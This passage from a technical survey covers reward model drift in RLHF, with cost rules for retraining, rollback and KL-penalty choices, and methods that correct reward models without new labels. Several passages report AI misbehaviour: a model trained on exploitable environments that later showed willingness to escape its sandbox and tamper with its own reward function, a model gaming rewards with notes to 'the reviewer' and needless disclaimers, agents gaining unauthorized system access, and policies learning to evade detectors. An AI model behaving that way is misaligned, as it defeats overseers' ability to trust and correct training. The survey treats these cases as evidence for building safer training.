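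An alarm based on audit labels responds directly to the reward model's accuracy, but its timing does not depend on how much retraining costs.

### A simple cost rule

Suppose retraining costs C, and the loss from using an outdated reward model grows by a with every training step since the last retraining. A developer who retrains every T steps then pays on average

C/T + aT/2

per step. This is smallest at T = √(2C/a), when the accumulated loss, aT²/2, has just reached C. The rule is therefore to add up the loss since the last retraining, and to retrain when the total equals the cost of retraining.

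For example, let retraining take 2,000 labels at $3 each and $2,000 of computation, so that C is $8,000. A step of policy training costs $40. A fresh reward model misranks 25% of the policy's answer pairs, and its error rate rises by one percentage point every 100 steps. At an error rate of 50%, the reward model does no better than a coin toss, so assume that training steps lose their value in proportion, from no loss at 25% to a total loss at 50%. Each extra point of error then wastes $1.60 per step, which makes a equal to $0.016 and the best interval 1,000 steps. (All these numbers are invented.)

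| Retrain every | Error rate just before retraining | Retraining cost per step | Loss from an outdated reward model per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 27.5% | $32 | $2 | $34 |
| 500 steps | 30% | $16 | $4 | $20 |
| 1,000 steps | 35% | $8 | $8 | $16 |
| 2,000 steps | 45% | $4 | $16 | $20 |

The developer does not need precise estimates of C and a. Retraining twice or half as often as ideal raises the total by only 25%, and because of the square root, an estimate of C or a would have to be off by a factor of four to shift the retraining frequency that much.

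In this example, the earlier CUSUM with 50 audit labels every 100 steps would raise its alarm at about step 1,070, ignoring chance fluctuations. That is close to the best time to retrain, but only by luck, because the alarm's timing doesn't depend on the cost of retraining. The best interval would be 500 steps if retraining cost $2,000 and 2,000 steps if it cost $32,000. The audit labels add $1.50 per step. The developer can recover most of that cost by putting the 500 labels from each 1,000 steps into the next training set, as long as they use fresh labels to set the new reward model's baseline.

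The formula also assumes a long run. If a developer retrains once in a run of N steps, retraining halfway through saves the most, aN²/4. In runs shorter than about 1,400 steps, this is less than $8,000, so no retraining pays for itself. Retraining near the end of a long run doesn't pay for itself either. With 200 steps left and an error rate of 35%, it would save only about $3,200.

Wasted computation may be the smaller part of the loss. Past the peak in gold reward, further steps make the policy worse, and bad behavior can spread to other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments (tasks together with their scoring) it knew were exploitable. In later simulations, the model showed a propensity to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. If such damage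 made the loss from each outdated step four times as large, the best interval in the example would shrink to 500 steps.

### Cost-aware retraining on data streams

Researchers have tested more sophisticated cost rules on ordinary data streams. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) estimate a "staleness cost" from a model's errors on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the inputs the model currently receives. In their example, a firm that predicts house prices gains little from retraining if prices have changed for studio apartments but customers ask only about mansions. Similarly, a reward model's mistakes on short answers do no harm if the policy no longer writes any.

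One method measures the cost of retraining in wrong predictions. If training takes 5 seconds and a developer sets its cost at 150, each second is equivalent to 30 wrong predictions. One version of the method retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have minimized total cost on past data.

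On a stream of electricity prices, the version with a threshold on current staleness cost 8% more than the best schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs. Retraining at every alarm cost 157% more with the Drift Detection Method and 286% more with ADWIN. The threshold rule retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for the Drift Detection Method and 20 for ADWIN. It was less accurate, at 68% against 73% and 72%, but a cost rule is supposed to accept some errors when preventing them would be too expensive. The paper's abstract claims better accuracy than the detectors, but ADWIN was more accurate on all three real-world streams.

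The threshold on current staleness also beat the threshold on accumulated staleness in eight of nine streams. In the reward model example, the two thresholds give the same schedule, because the accumulated loss reaches $8,000 just as the error rate reaches 35%. A developer could therefore retrain when the audited error rate reaches 35%.

An even simpler rule, from *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), is to retrain if the expected loss over the next period exceeds the cost of retraining. This rule can delay retraining far too long, because it counts only the next period's loss, while the benefits of retraining last for many periods. In the example, even a useless reward model wastes only $4,000 over 100 steps, so a developer who applied the rule every 100 steps would never spend $8,000 on retraining. Katz acknowledges that a full solution would take later periods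 into account. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a rule of this kind, it retrained less often than the best schedule on all nine streams.

A second rule in Katz's paper helps with uncertain alarms. It recommends retraining when the probability that the model is outdated exceeds

cost of retraining needlessly / (cost of retraining needlessly + cost of wrongly waiting)

If needless retraining wastes $8,000 and wrongly waiting wastes $24,000, retraining is worthwhile when the probability that the reward model has lost accuracy is above 25%. Suppose only one in ten alarms about answer length comes from a real loss of accuracy. Such an alarm alone does not justify retraining, but 160 audit labels would cost $480 and could show whether accuracy has fallen.

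Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast future accuracy instead of reacting to its current level. They add up the average error in each period and a charge α for each retraining, where

α = cost of one retraining / (cost of one wrong prediction × predictions per period)

Their method fits a small regression to the accuracy of earlier models and uses it to predict the total cost with and without retraining now. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the two totals, each set so that the true total has a 95% chance of being no higher.

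This method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. On the electricity data, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap (α = 0.1) and never when it was expensive (α = 0.9). The forecasting method retrained 2.5 and 0.1 times, respectively. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases, too rarely when retraining was cheap and too often when it was expensive. Regol and colleagues also found that a wrong value of α did little harm, which agrees with the flat minimum in the worked example.

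They also prove that the best schedule retrains at most T − √(α/L) times in T periods, where L is the most the error can change when the training data is one period newer. In the example, with periods of 100 steps, α is 0.5 and L is 0.01, so the bound rules out retraining in runs of up to 800 steps. The direct calculation above, which assumes the error grows steadily, rules it out in runs of up to about 1,400 steps.

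Detectors do much better when they are tuned to the costs. In a simulation, Katz compared a fixed interval, a CUSUM and a rule based on how far an up-to-date copy of the model had moved from the one in use. He tuned all three to minimize the same total cost. In the main comparison, the third rule's total cost was about 32% lower than the fixed interval's on average, but only 2.5% lower than CUSUM's. CUSUM usually had the lowest total cost when the cost of retraining was very low. When nothing changed, the fixed interval still retrained about 47 times in 200 periods, CUSUM 8 times and the third rule 1.4 times.

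Before starting a full round of retraining, a developer could train a copy of the reward model on some of the audit labels and test both the copy and the original on the rest. This would measure how much retraining helps. But a few hundred labels may be too few to improve the copy, so a poor result would not show that a full round is pointless.

These studies used small prediction models and had labelled data readily available. The forecasting method also needs a history of earlier models, which a developer using their first reward model does not have. Policy training causes most reward model drift, so a developer can prevent most further drift by stopping training, but these rules do not include that option.

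### What developers say they do

Early accounts of RLHF mostly describe repeated rounds of labelling, without a drift detector or an explicit cost rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) kept collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model as its summarization policy improved. Labellers preferred this policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries. For continuing a text in a given style, collecting labels only once worked about as well and was much simpler.

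In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and other sources, including the original reference summaries. The researchers changed their procedures as labels accumulated, rather than working in exact rounds.

Weekly updates came later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper explains that labels collected on newer policies cover high-quality answers much better, which should help the reward model distinguish between them more finely. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. The researchers also deployed several snapshots of the policy at once, which gives annotators more varied answers to compare.

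*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that its own project and Meta's Llama 2 project typically updated their models weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest versions. Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the Llama 2 training mix throughout, so its reward models never depended on the latest labels alone. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), calls such repeated rounds effective but expensive and slow.

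This evidence doesn't show that a week is the right interval. A policy might take 500 or 50,000 steps in a week, depending on the hardware, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details of both projects are not fully public. Meta's more recent reward models for social chat were right on only 56% to 62% of the following month's conversations, so a month may be too long for a product that changes quickly. Ackermann and colleagues varied the retraining interval, though they reweighted old labels instead of collecting fresh ones.

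Recent public accounts seem to cover faulty training environments more than how often developers retrain reward models. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour, and changed the environments so the model would not learn it again.

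In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct alarms as false positives. Over the summer, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, the company also paused its riskier environments for several weeks. One other leading laboratory had already disclosed a similar pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

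Anthropic's account shows that a large developer will give up several days of training when it finds reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about reward model drift, because Anthropic attributes the hacking to the environments and does not specify how it computed the honesty reward.

### Stopping early or returning to a checkpoint

Stopping takes the least work of any response, and is often a good choice late in a run. In the earlier scaling-law example, stopping after about 625 steps would secure 92% of the peak gold reward, while continuing for about 2,700 steps would lose the whole gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err toward stopping early.

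If the alarm comes after the peak, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. To choose one, people can compare answers from different checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint wrote each answer. Detecting that one checkpoint wins 60% of the time takes about 190 comparisons, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually too similar to tell apart with a practical number of comparisons, but then the choice between them hardly matters.

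A rollback must use a checkpoint from before the problem began, not just before the alarm. The earlier CUSUM took an average of 250 steps to detect the change, or 450 with late labels. Some delays are longer, so the developer should keep checkpoints from at least the last 1,000 steps. The last time the CUSUM's sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began.

Rolling back to a checkpoint helps only if the developer also corrects the reward, as Anthropic did. In coding experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the policy resumed exploiting the flawed tests within 22 steps after they were reintroduced.

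If the developer has corrected the reward, the policy may be able to unlearn the behaviour without a rollback. This works only while the policy still writes enough answers without the behaviour for training to reinforce. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, policies carried over from one iteration to the next no longer did. An early rollback may be unnecessary, but if the developer waits, a rollback will discard more training and may by then be the only thing that works.

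All this assumes that problems develop slowly enough for someone to notice. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the February rollback, argues that developers can revert quickly because such problems have so far appeared gradually, and warns that this may not last. If a policy went from no exploitation to almost complete exploitation between two audits, the developer would need a checkpoint from before the first audit.

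While waiting for audit labels, a developer can pause training or continue. If the hardware would otherwise sit idle, continuing costs nothing extra, because the developer can save a checkpoint and discard the later steps if the labels confirm the problem. If other work could use the hardware, running 200 more steps risks wasting $8,000 of computation in the cost example. With a 25% chance that the alarm is correct, the expected waste is $2,000, which the developer can weigh against the cost of a delay.

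Slowing down by lowering the learning rate makes the policy change less between audits, so the same number of labels per step detects a problem before it has gone as far. However, the run takes longer to make the same progress.

### Tightening the KL penalty or penalizing uncertain scores

A higher KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. In the ibuprofen example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 would make the padded answer rarer but the careless one more common, because the penalty discourages good and bad changes alike. The mean score by the annotators' standard would rise only from 0.59 to 0.66, while retraining the reward model on fresh labels raised it to 0.88.

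In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At the same KL distance, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL distance, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why, and they warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

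Later results are mixed. Coste and colleagues needed only a small penalty to prevent overoptimization once they used an ensemble of reward models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, gold reward levelled off instead of falling in the runs with a penalty. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a KL penalty in coding, medical chat and biography tasks, and their policy learned to exploit the reward in all three. A tighter penalty can therefore delay the exploitation while annotators work, but the developer still has to correct the reward.

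Penalizing uncertain scores is more selective, because it mainly discourages answers on which several reward models disagree. But it misses errors the models share, and it makes their disagreement less useful as a warning.

If a detector penalizes a policy during training, the policy may learn to evade the detector instead of stopping the behaviour, as Wong and colleagues found. The detector can then stop catching the problem. A developer should therefore keep at least one signal, preferably audit labels, out of the reward. Anthropic similarly modified a new classifier for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

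Rollbacks can also weaken a signal. If a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint whenever one detector flags a problem, and retrains until it flags nothing, the final policy may have a fault that the detector misses. Redwood Research makes this point about selecting against observed reward hacking in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. After a rollback, the developer should check the new run with a signal that wasn't used in deciding to roll back.

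### Matching the response to the alarm

The responses below follow from the evidence and calculations above. No published study appears to have compared them on the same RLHF run.

| Alarm | First response | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has used up its KL budget, or scores, length or ensemble disagreement have changed | Save a checkpoint and collect about 160 audit labels | Continue if accuracy has held up; pause if other work can use the hardware |
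| Audit labels show lower accuracy early in a long run | Estimate the loss over the remaining steps | Retrain on fresh labels if that loss exceeds the cost of retraining |
| Audit labels show lower accuracy near the end of a run | Stop training | Have people compare recent checkpoints and keep the best |
| Accuracy has also fallen on old pairs | Check the labelling instructions and the annotators' consistency | Re-label the affected pairs before retraining |
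| The policy exploits a known flaw in a minority of its answers | Correct the reward | Continue from the current policy and check that the behaviour becomes rarer |
| The policy exploits a known flaw in nearly all its answers | Correct the reward and return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour spread | Check the new run with a signal that is not part of the reward |
| People prefer an earlier checkpoint, but nobody knows why | Return to that checkpoint | Tighten the KL penalty or train more slowly while looking for the cause |

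## Correcting the reward model without new human labels

Several methods retrain the reward model without new human labels, using the old comparisons, the policy's current answers and the reward model's own scores. Zhao's proof limits what these methods can achieve, because each has to assume something about how people would judge the new answers.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

Some old comparisons matter more to the current policy than others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each one by an importance weight:

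w = π(preferred) π(rejected) / (π₀(preferred) π₀(rejected))

As before, π is the current policy and π₀ is the reference policy that generated the old answers. The weighted loss, averaged over the old comparisons, equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. The formula omits the annotators' choice on the assumption that they would judge a given pair the same way as before.

In the ibuprofen example, the policy at β = 0.5 gives the padded answer C 7.8 times as often as the reference policy did, the good answer A 0.39 times as often, and the careless answer B 0.05 times as often. A comparison of A with C therefore has a weight of about 3, and a comparison of A with B about 0.02. Each of the few old labels comparing A with C counts roughly 150 times as much as a label comparing A with B.

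The only new information is the policy's probabilities, which show which old labels are relevant but contain no information about what people prefer. In the length example, every informative old comparison is between a 100-word response and a 200-word one, so they all get the same weight and the reward model still learns that longer is better.

Weighting also helps only if the reward model can't fit all the comparisons at once, so that fitting some better means fitting others worse. If the reward model is well specified, Ge and colleagues' result implies that ordinary training already makes nearly the best use of the old data, and weights mostly add noise.

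Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weighted fit. Let θ̃ be the weights of the reward model fitted to N reweighted comparisons, and θₜ the best possible weights for the current policy's answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Lₜ(θ̃) − Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ 4Wℜ + WC√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

W is the largest importance weight, C is the largest loss on any comparison, and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this kind of reward model could fit random labels. The right-hand side goes to zero as N grows.

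For language models, though, W can be very large. If the log-ratio for one pair is 10 nats, its weight is about 22,000. Since the second term shrinks as 1/√N, offsetting a weight that large takes nearly 500 million times as many comparisons.

A rough calculation shows how quickly full weighting reduces the effective sample size. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the policy is at a KL distance of K nats, N weighted comparisons carry about as much information as N × exp(−4K) unweighted ones. The 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues had would be equivalent to about 93 at 2 nats and fewer than two at 3 nats. The policies in their experiments moved by tens of nats.

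### The algorithm and its results

Updating the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons. All weights are 1 at this point, because the current policy is still the reference policy.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 sampled answers, with the usual KL penalty.
3. Compute the importance weights for the new policy and retrain the reward model on the reweighted comparisons.
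4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimizer and the value function (the part of PPO that predicts the expected reward), and return to step 2.

Reweighting is meant to make the reward model accurate near the current policy, so the KL reference moves to that policy, and the penalty should keep the next stage of training close to it.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, both to label the old comparisons and to measure how often the trained policies' answers beat reference answers. The table gives these win rates.

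| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

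The first row averages three random seeds, and the others are single runs. In the summary tasks, standard training used as many sampled answers as the three stages combined, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The gains persisted when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three stages took 653 minutes, 19% longer than standard training. One run reached 71.7% after three stages and 74.9% after five, but the fifth stage added only half a percentage point.

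### How much the weights contribute

These gains are large for a method that uses no new labels, but the importance weights probably explain little of them. Ackermann and colleagues limited the noise in the language-model experiments by raising every weight to the power 0.001. A log-ratio of 50 nats then gives a weight of only about 1.05.

Ackermann and colleagues also mixed a tenth of the current policy's probability into the denominator. This caps the ratio at 10 before the power is applied, and the final weight at about 1.002. A comparison with a log ratio of −50 nats still gets a weight of about 0.95, so the retrained reward model minimizes almost the same loss as the original one. They describe this setting as roughly a geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens, but for two answers of 106 tokens each, a geometric mean would require a power of about 0.005.

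Flattening the weights less doesn't reveal a benefit from them either. At a power of 0.03, a log-ratio of 50 nats gives a weight of 4.5, which should be large enough to matter. In single two-stage runs without the cap, the win rate was 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. All four beat standard training (64.4%), but the win rate did not consistently rise with stronger weighting.

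Moving the KL reference seems to matter more than correcting the reward model. In an ablation with one seed, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without correcting the reward model. Resetting only the value function and optimizer made almost no difference, at 60.0%.

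The exact formula for the optimal policy suggests why moving the reference has such an effect. The first stage multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β). If the reward model stays the same, each later stage multiplies them by the same factor, giving exp(mr/β) after m stages. Three stages with a penalty of β therefore lead to the same policy as one stage with a penalty of β/3. Real training stops short of this optimum, and Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β in standard training helped but did not match their method.

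A weaker penalty helps only while the policy has not yet reached its peak gold reward. In the ibuprofen example, two stages at β = 1 with an unchanged reward model would produce the β = 0.5 policy, and the mean score by the annotators' standard would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

The last 4.2 points, from 67.5% to 71.7%, could come from the weights, from chance, or from retraining itself. A reward model retrained on the same comparisons can make somewhat different mistakes, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. The experiments don't include retraining without weights, the comparison needed to tell these explanations apart. The best evidence for the weights is the toy problem described earlier, where Ackermann and colleagues used them at full strength with a very small reward model.

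The theory also suggests retraining as often as possible, but longer intervals did better. With 100,000 sampled answers between retrainings, the policy reached a higher gold score than with 50,000 or 25,000, and it also scored higher at the same KL distance. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause. It restarts from scratch after each switch and remains inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 answers, which make up much of a short interval. An algorithm that doesn't learn a value function might therefore work better with shorter intervals, but they didn't test this.

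Developers can use the method only if they know the probability that the original policy gave to each old answer. That rules out most public preference datasets, whose answers come from many models.

### Using the policy's unlabelled answers

A second group of methods shows the reward model the policy's current answers without saying which are better.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from the observation that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together as PPO continues. They took this as a loss of the ability to tell answers apart, and designed an update that restores the spread. Each step has four parts:

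1. Sample several current answers to each prompt and compute J, which grows with the absolute differences between their scores.
2. Move the reward model's weights θ a small distance η in the direction that increases J, giving temporary weights θ′.
3. Compute the ordinary loss L on old comparisons using θ′.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights θ.

For a small η, the loss in step 3 is approximately

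L(θ) + η ∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ)

The second term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, a step that lowers the loss on old comparisons also spreads out the scores of new answers. All the information about quality still comes from the old labels, since the new answers show only where the reward model's scores are close together.

However, J depends on the size of the differences and not on their direction. If the reward model scores C above A, raising C's score or lowering A's increases J. A small spread can also be correct if the answers are about equally good.

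Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM with 7-billion-parameter models over four or five rounds of policy training, reusing the original comparisons throughout. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of the starting model, on 100 prompts per dataset. The remainder includes ties.

| Dataset | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
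| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Human judges gave similar results. The win rate fell in the last round on all three datasets, and on the dialogue data the reward was still rising at that point. Each fall is small for a sample of 100 prompts, but together they look like overoptimization that MetaRM delayed but did not prevent. MetaRM's best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, for example by 65% to 5% on helpfulness. But Dou and colleagues didn't run PPO for as many rounds with a reward model retrained in the ordinary way, so part of the advantage may come from the additional training.

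### Making old and new answers look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, change the reward model's internal representation so that preference labels on old answers also help it score new ones. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic to the reward model, which is a second output trained to give old answers higher values than new ones, with a limit on how steeply its values can change. The largest average gap between the two sets of values estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The rest of the model learns to shrink this gap while also predicting the old preference labels.

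Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound:

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

Here the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer in a pair, and K limits how fast its score can change between similar answers. The bound requires people's preferences to carry over between similar pairs, an assumption that the proof leaves out. Suppose old answers have 100 or 200 words, new ones have 110 or 210, and annotators prefer longer answers up to a strict limit of 205 words. A reward model whose score is the length in hundreds of words has an error of 27% on the old pair and 73% on the new one. With K = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound puts the error on the new pair at no more than 32%.

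DIAL works best when the old and new data contain the same mix of good and bad answers in different forms. For instance, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English comparisons and adapted them to unlabelled Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, which raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. Matching the two sets makes sense here because each translated answer has an English counterpart of the same quality.

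Policy training changes how common each kind of answer is. In the ibuprofen example, padded answers rise from 10% to 78%. To make the two sets of representations identical, the reward model would have to represent at least 68% of the current answers as another kind, for example by representing padded answers as good or careless ones. The average score of the new answers would also have to equal that of the old ones, even if the policy had improved. Wu and Choudhury give this part of the loss a small weight, so the distributions match only partially, and they acknowledge that the model can match the wrong groups.

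One experiment tested DIAL during policy training. A 2-billion-parameter policy learned which of 227 borderline questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process, to answer and which to refuse. After each pass through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Across three seeds, the policy learned the correct choices faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. This is direct evidence that unlabelled answers can help during PPO, but the experiment covered only the choice between complying and refusing, which probably gives the reward model two clear groups to match.

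Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, present another way to learn a representation from unlabelled answers. They sample two of the policy's answers to the same prompt and treat them as two views of the same content. While the reward model learns from the old comparisons, an extra loss term trains it to keep what the two answers have in common and discard what differs. This is meant to remove superficial features such as wording.

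The assumption is doubtful for a reward model, which has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt. If A and C had identical representations, they would have identical scores. The method also differs from MetaRM, which spreads out the scores of such answers, yet the papers on both methods reported better policies. Part of the benefit may come from training the reward model and the policy a second time.

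The gains were small. On 805 prompts, simulated annotators preferred Lang and colleagues' policy to a fixed reference model 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human annotators, the win rates were 56.5% for Lang and colleagues' policy and 55.1% for PPO. For two independent win rates on this many prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points.

### When the system labels its own answers

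Other methods generate the missing labels themselves. A reward model that labels a pair by its own scores and then trains on that label, for instance, can become more confident in a mistake, because the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, whichever answer is really better. In the ibuprofen example, the reward model already gives C an 82% chance of beating A, when the correct figure is 38%. If self-training doubles the gap between their scores to 3 points, the prediction rises to 95% and the average log loss on real judgements rises from 1.14 to 1.92.

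Self-labelling can still correct some errors through generalization. If most of the generated labels are right, the reward model may learn a feature from them that corrects its ranking of other pairs. This works for scattered mistakes but not for a consistent bias, such as a preference for padding, because the generated labels contain the same bias.

Lang and colleagues' second method takes its labels from agreement among the policy's answers. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a smaller language model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the method labels the highest-scoring answer in that group as preferred and a random answer from another group as rejected. This adds information about the policy's consistency, which is a sensible guide when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones.

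How often an answer appears is a poor guide to its quality after reward hacking, because the exploit becomes the most common answer. If 78% of the policy's answers were padded, at least half of the ten sampled answers would be padded about 99% of the time. The method would then label C as better than A, although annotators usually prefer A.

Lang and colleagues found that their generated labels agreed with simulated annotators 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels may also train the reward model to favour longer answers. The resulting policy beat the reference model 50.2% of the time, 3.4 points more than PPO. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and scored the policies with their gold model, it did worse than standard training in three of four settings. For summaries by Qwen,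 for example, it scored 72.8% against 80.5% for standard training. Their version used fewer sampled answers than standard training in the summary tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

### Adding the policy's internal state

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's last-layer vectors for each answer as an additional input, through a small attention module. They found that answers with similar vectors tended to have similar preference labels and scores, so the vectors may contain information about quality that the reward model lacks.

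After each policy update, R2M uses the reward model's own scores to label the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. A second loss term widens the differences among all the scores for a prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores average out under this term. Consistent errors do not average out, because the term widens the same wrong gap each time.

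R2M nevertheless improved accuracy on labels it had not generated. On the test set of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the original reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly. Adding the untrained attention module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another, but after training it rose to 77.4% and 78.6%. This is the most encouraging result for self-labelling, although the test set doesn't measure accuracy on the policy's current answers.

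Ablations suggest that the policy's vectors contribute to R2M's gains. In the chat experiments with an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Self-labelling without the vectors raised it to 31.0%, and replacing the vectors with random noise lowered it to 25.4%. On summaries, full R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while self-labelling without the vectors lowered it to 66.9%. Further training on UltraFeedback's own labels also lowered it, to 67.3%, so self-labelling may not have caused the drop.

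### Comparing answers with an expected score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, rely even more directly on the reward model's own judgement. Their method, SAVE, adds an output V that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. At each training step, it:

1. samples a group of answers and subtracts V from each score;
2. drops answers whose scores are close to V, with a threshold that loosens over the run, and skips prompts that don't have answers left on both sides;
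3. trains the reward model to raise the scores above V and lower those below it;
4. moves V towards the group's new average, and updates the policy using the new scores.

The policy's answers are new, but every judgement about them comes from the reward model. In the ibuprofen example at β = 0.5, the average score is 2.15. The padded answer scores 0.35 above that and the good answer 1.15 below it. If both pass the threshold, SAVE raises the padded answer's score and lowers the good one's.

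Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that policy training helps by finding answers that expose the reward model's errors. Their argument assumes that SAVE's loss rises as these errors grow. But that loss measures agreement with labels the reward model has just produced, so it can be low even when the reward model is consistently wrong.

They tested several versions of self-labelling on six benchmarks with labels from other sources. The table combines these results with those from the other checks above. Where it shows two results, they come from runs with different policies.

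| Source of the generated label | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two of its answers | Agreement with simulated annotators | 52% |
| Reward model scores two of the policy's answers | Same | 56% |
| Largest of several groups of answers | Same | 55% |
| Largest group, if it has at least half of the answers | Same | 59% |
| R2M, with the policy's vectors | UltraFeedback accuracy, initially 72.3% | 77.4% and 78.6% |
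| Highest score against lowest | Average of six benchmarks, initially 76.0% | 76.0% and 76.1% |
| Scores above or below the group's actual average | Same | 69.0% and 68.6% |
| SAVE, with the learned V | Same | 76.7% and 77.3% |

Using the group's actual average instead of V loses seven points, which is surprising because V is trained to predict that average. One likely reason is that some answers always score above the actual average and some below, so almost every prompt produces labels, even if all its answers are equally good. A learned V can be above or below every score in a group, in which case SAVE skips the prompt. SAVE itself adds about one point. Continued training on existing preference data gave 76.4%, so most of the improvement depends on which policy supplied the answers.

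Better benchmark accuracy carried over to training. A new policy trained against the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original. In the same experiments, R2M added 0.3 and 1.1 points for the two policies, much less than the 3.1 and 6.1 points that Huang and colleagues reported with the same policy algorithm, though the two teams used different reward models and judges.

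Only the first four rows of the table test labels on the policy's own answers. For those answers, the reward model agreed with the simulated annotators on only 56% of pairs, so its labels provide little correct information for self-training.

### Searching for misscored answers in advance

The methods above react to answers that the policy already gives. REFORM, a 2025 method, looks for answers that the reward model probably scores wrongly before the policy gives them. It uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards such answers, for example a good answer with a low score, and adds them to the reward model's training data.

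A search guided by the reward model's scores can find answers with surprising scores, but showing that a score is wrong requires separate evidence. If a model trained to answer well writes a low-scoring answer, its training is some evidence that the answer is good. This evidence can be misleading, because steering the model towards low scores may also make its answers worse. Searching early could still help remove exploits before the policy finds them, but the policy may later produce answers that the search never did.

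### Checking a correction with a few labels

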